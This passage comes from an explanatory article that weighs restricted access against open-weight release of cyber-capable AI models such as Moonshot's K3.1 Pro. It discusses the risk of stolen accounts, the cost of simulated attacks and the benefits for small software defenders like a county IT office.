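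Admitting more users also gives thieves more accounts to steal. If each account has a one-in-1,000 chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft is 18% with 200 accounts and 86% with 2,000. OpenAI can shut down a stolen account once it notices the misuse, so one theft wouldn't end the delay for every criminal. The county would probably gain more from a few thousand extra defenders than it would lose from a few accounts being stolen for a short time, if some of those defenders work on software it uses.

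### Release broadly

Moonshot argues that open weights let more organizations inspect and secure their own software, including older systems that receive little attention, AsiaOne reports. Much municipal software fits that description. AISI adds that users can run open-weight models privately and that the developer can't withdraw them. With such a model, the county's IT employee wouldn't have to send the firewall settings to an AI company or worry about another suspension like the one in June.

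Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. In AISI's July comparison, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. Lower prices would hardly help the county, whose main cost is staff time, but they might help a volunteer who wants to scan his code after every change. K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters, far too many for an office computer, so most small users would have to rent it from a hosting company and give up some of that privacy.

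Criminals get the same savings and privacy from an open release, and nobody can take the model away from them. An early open release would have exposed the county to the threat without delay, in April, when even the largest suppliers had barely begun their repairs.

Moonshot also accepts some limits on release. It removed hacking-related training data from K3.1 Pro and wrote that it aims not to publish weights that push cyber abilities beyond what already exists. A similar model trained with that data scored 90.5% on the company's exploit test, and removing the data eliminated only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

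Now that the files are public, small defenders face the risks of broad release, but they can also use its benefits. The land-records supplier can rent K3.1 Pro and scan its whole program this week without applying to anyone. A criminal can rent the same model but probably doesn't have the program's source code, so the supplier has an advantage if its two programmers can find the time.
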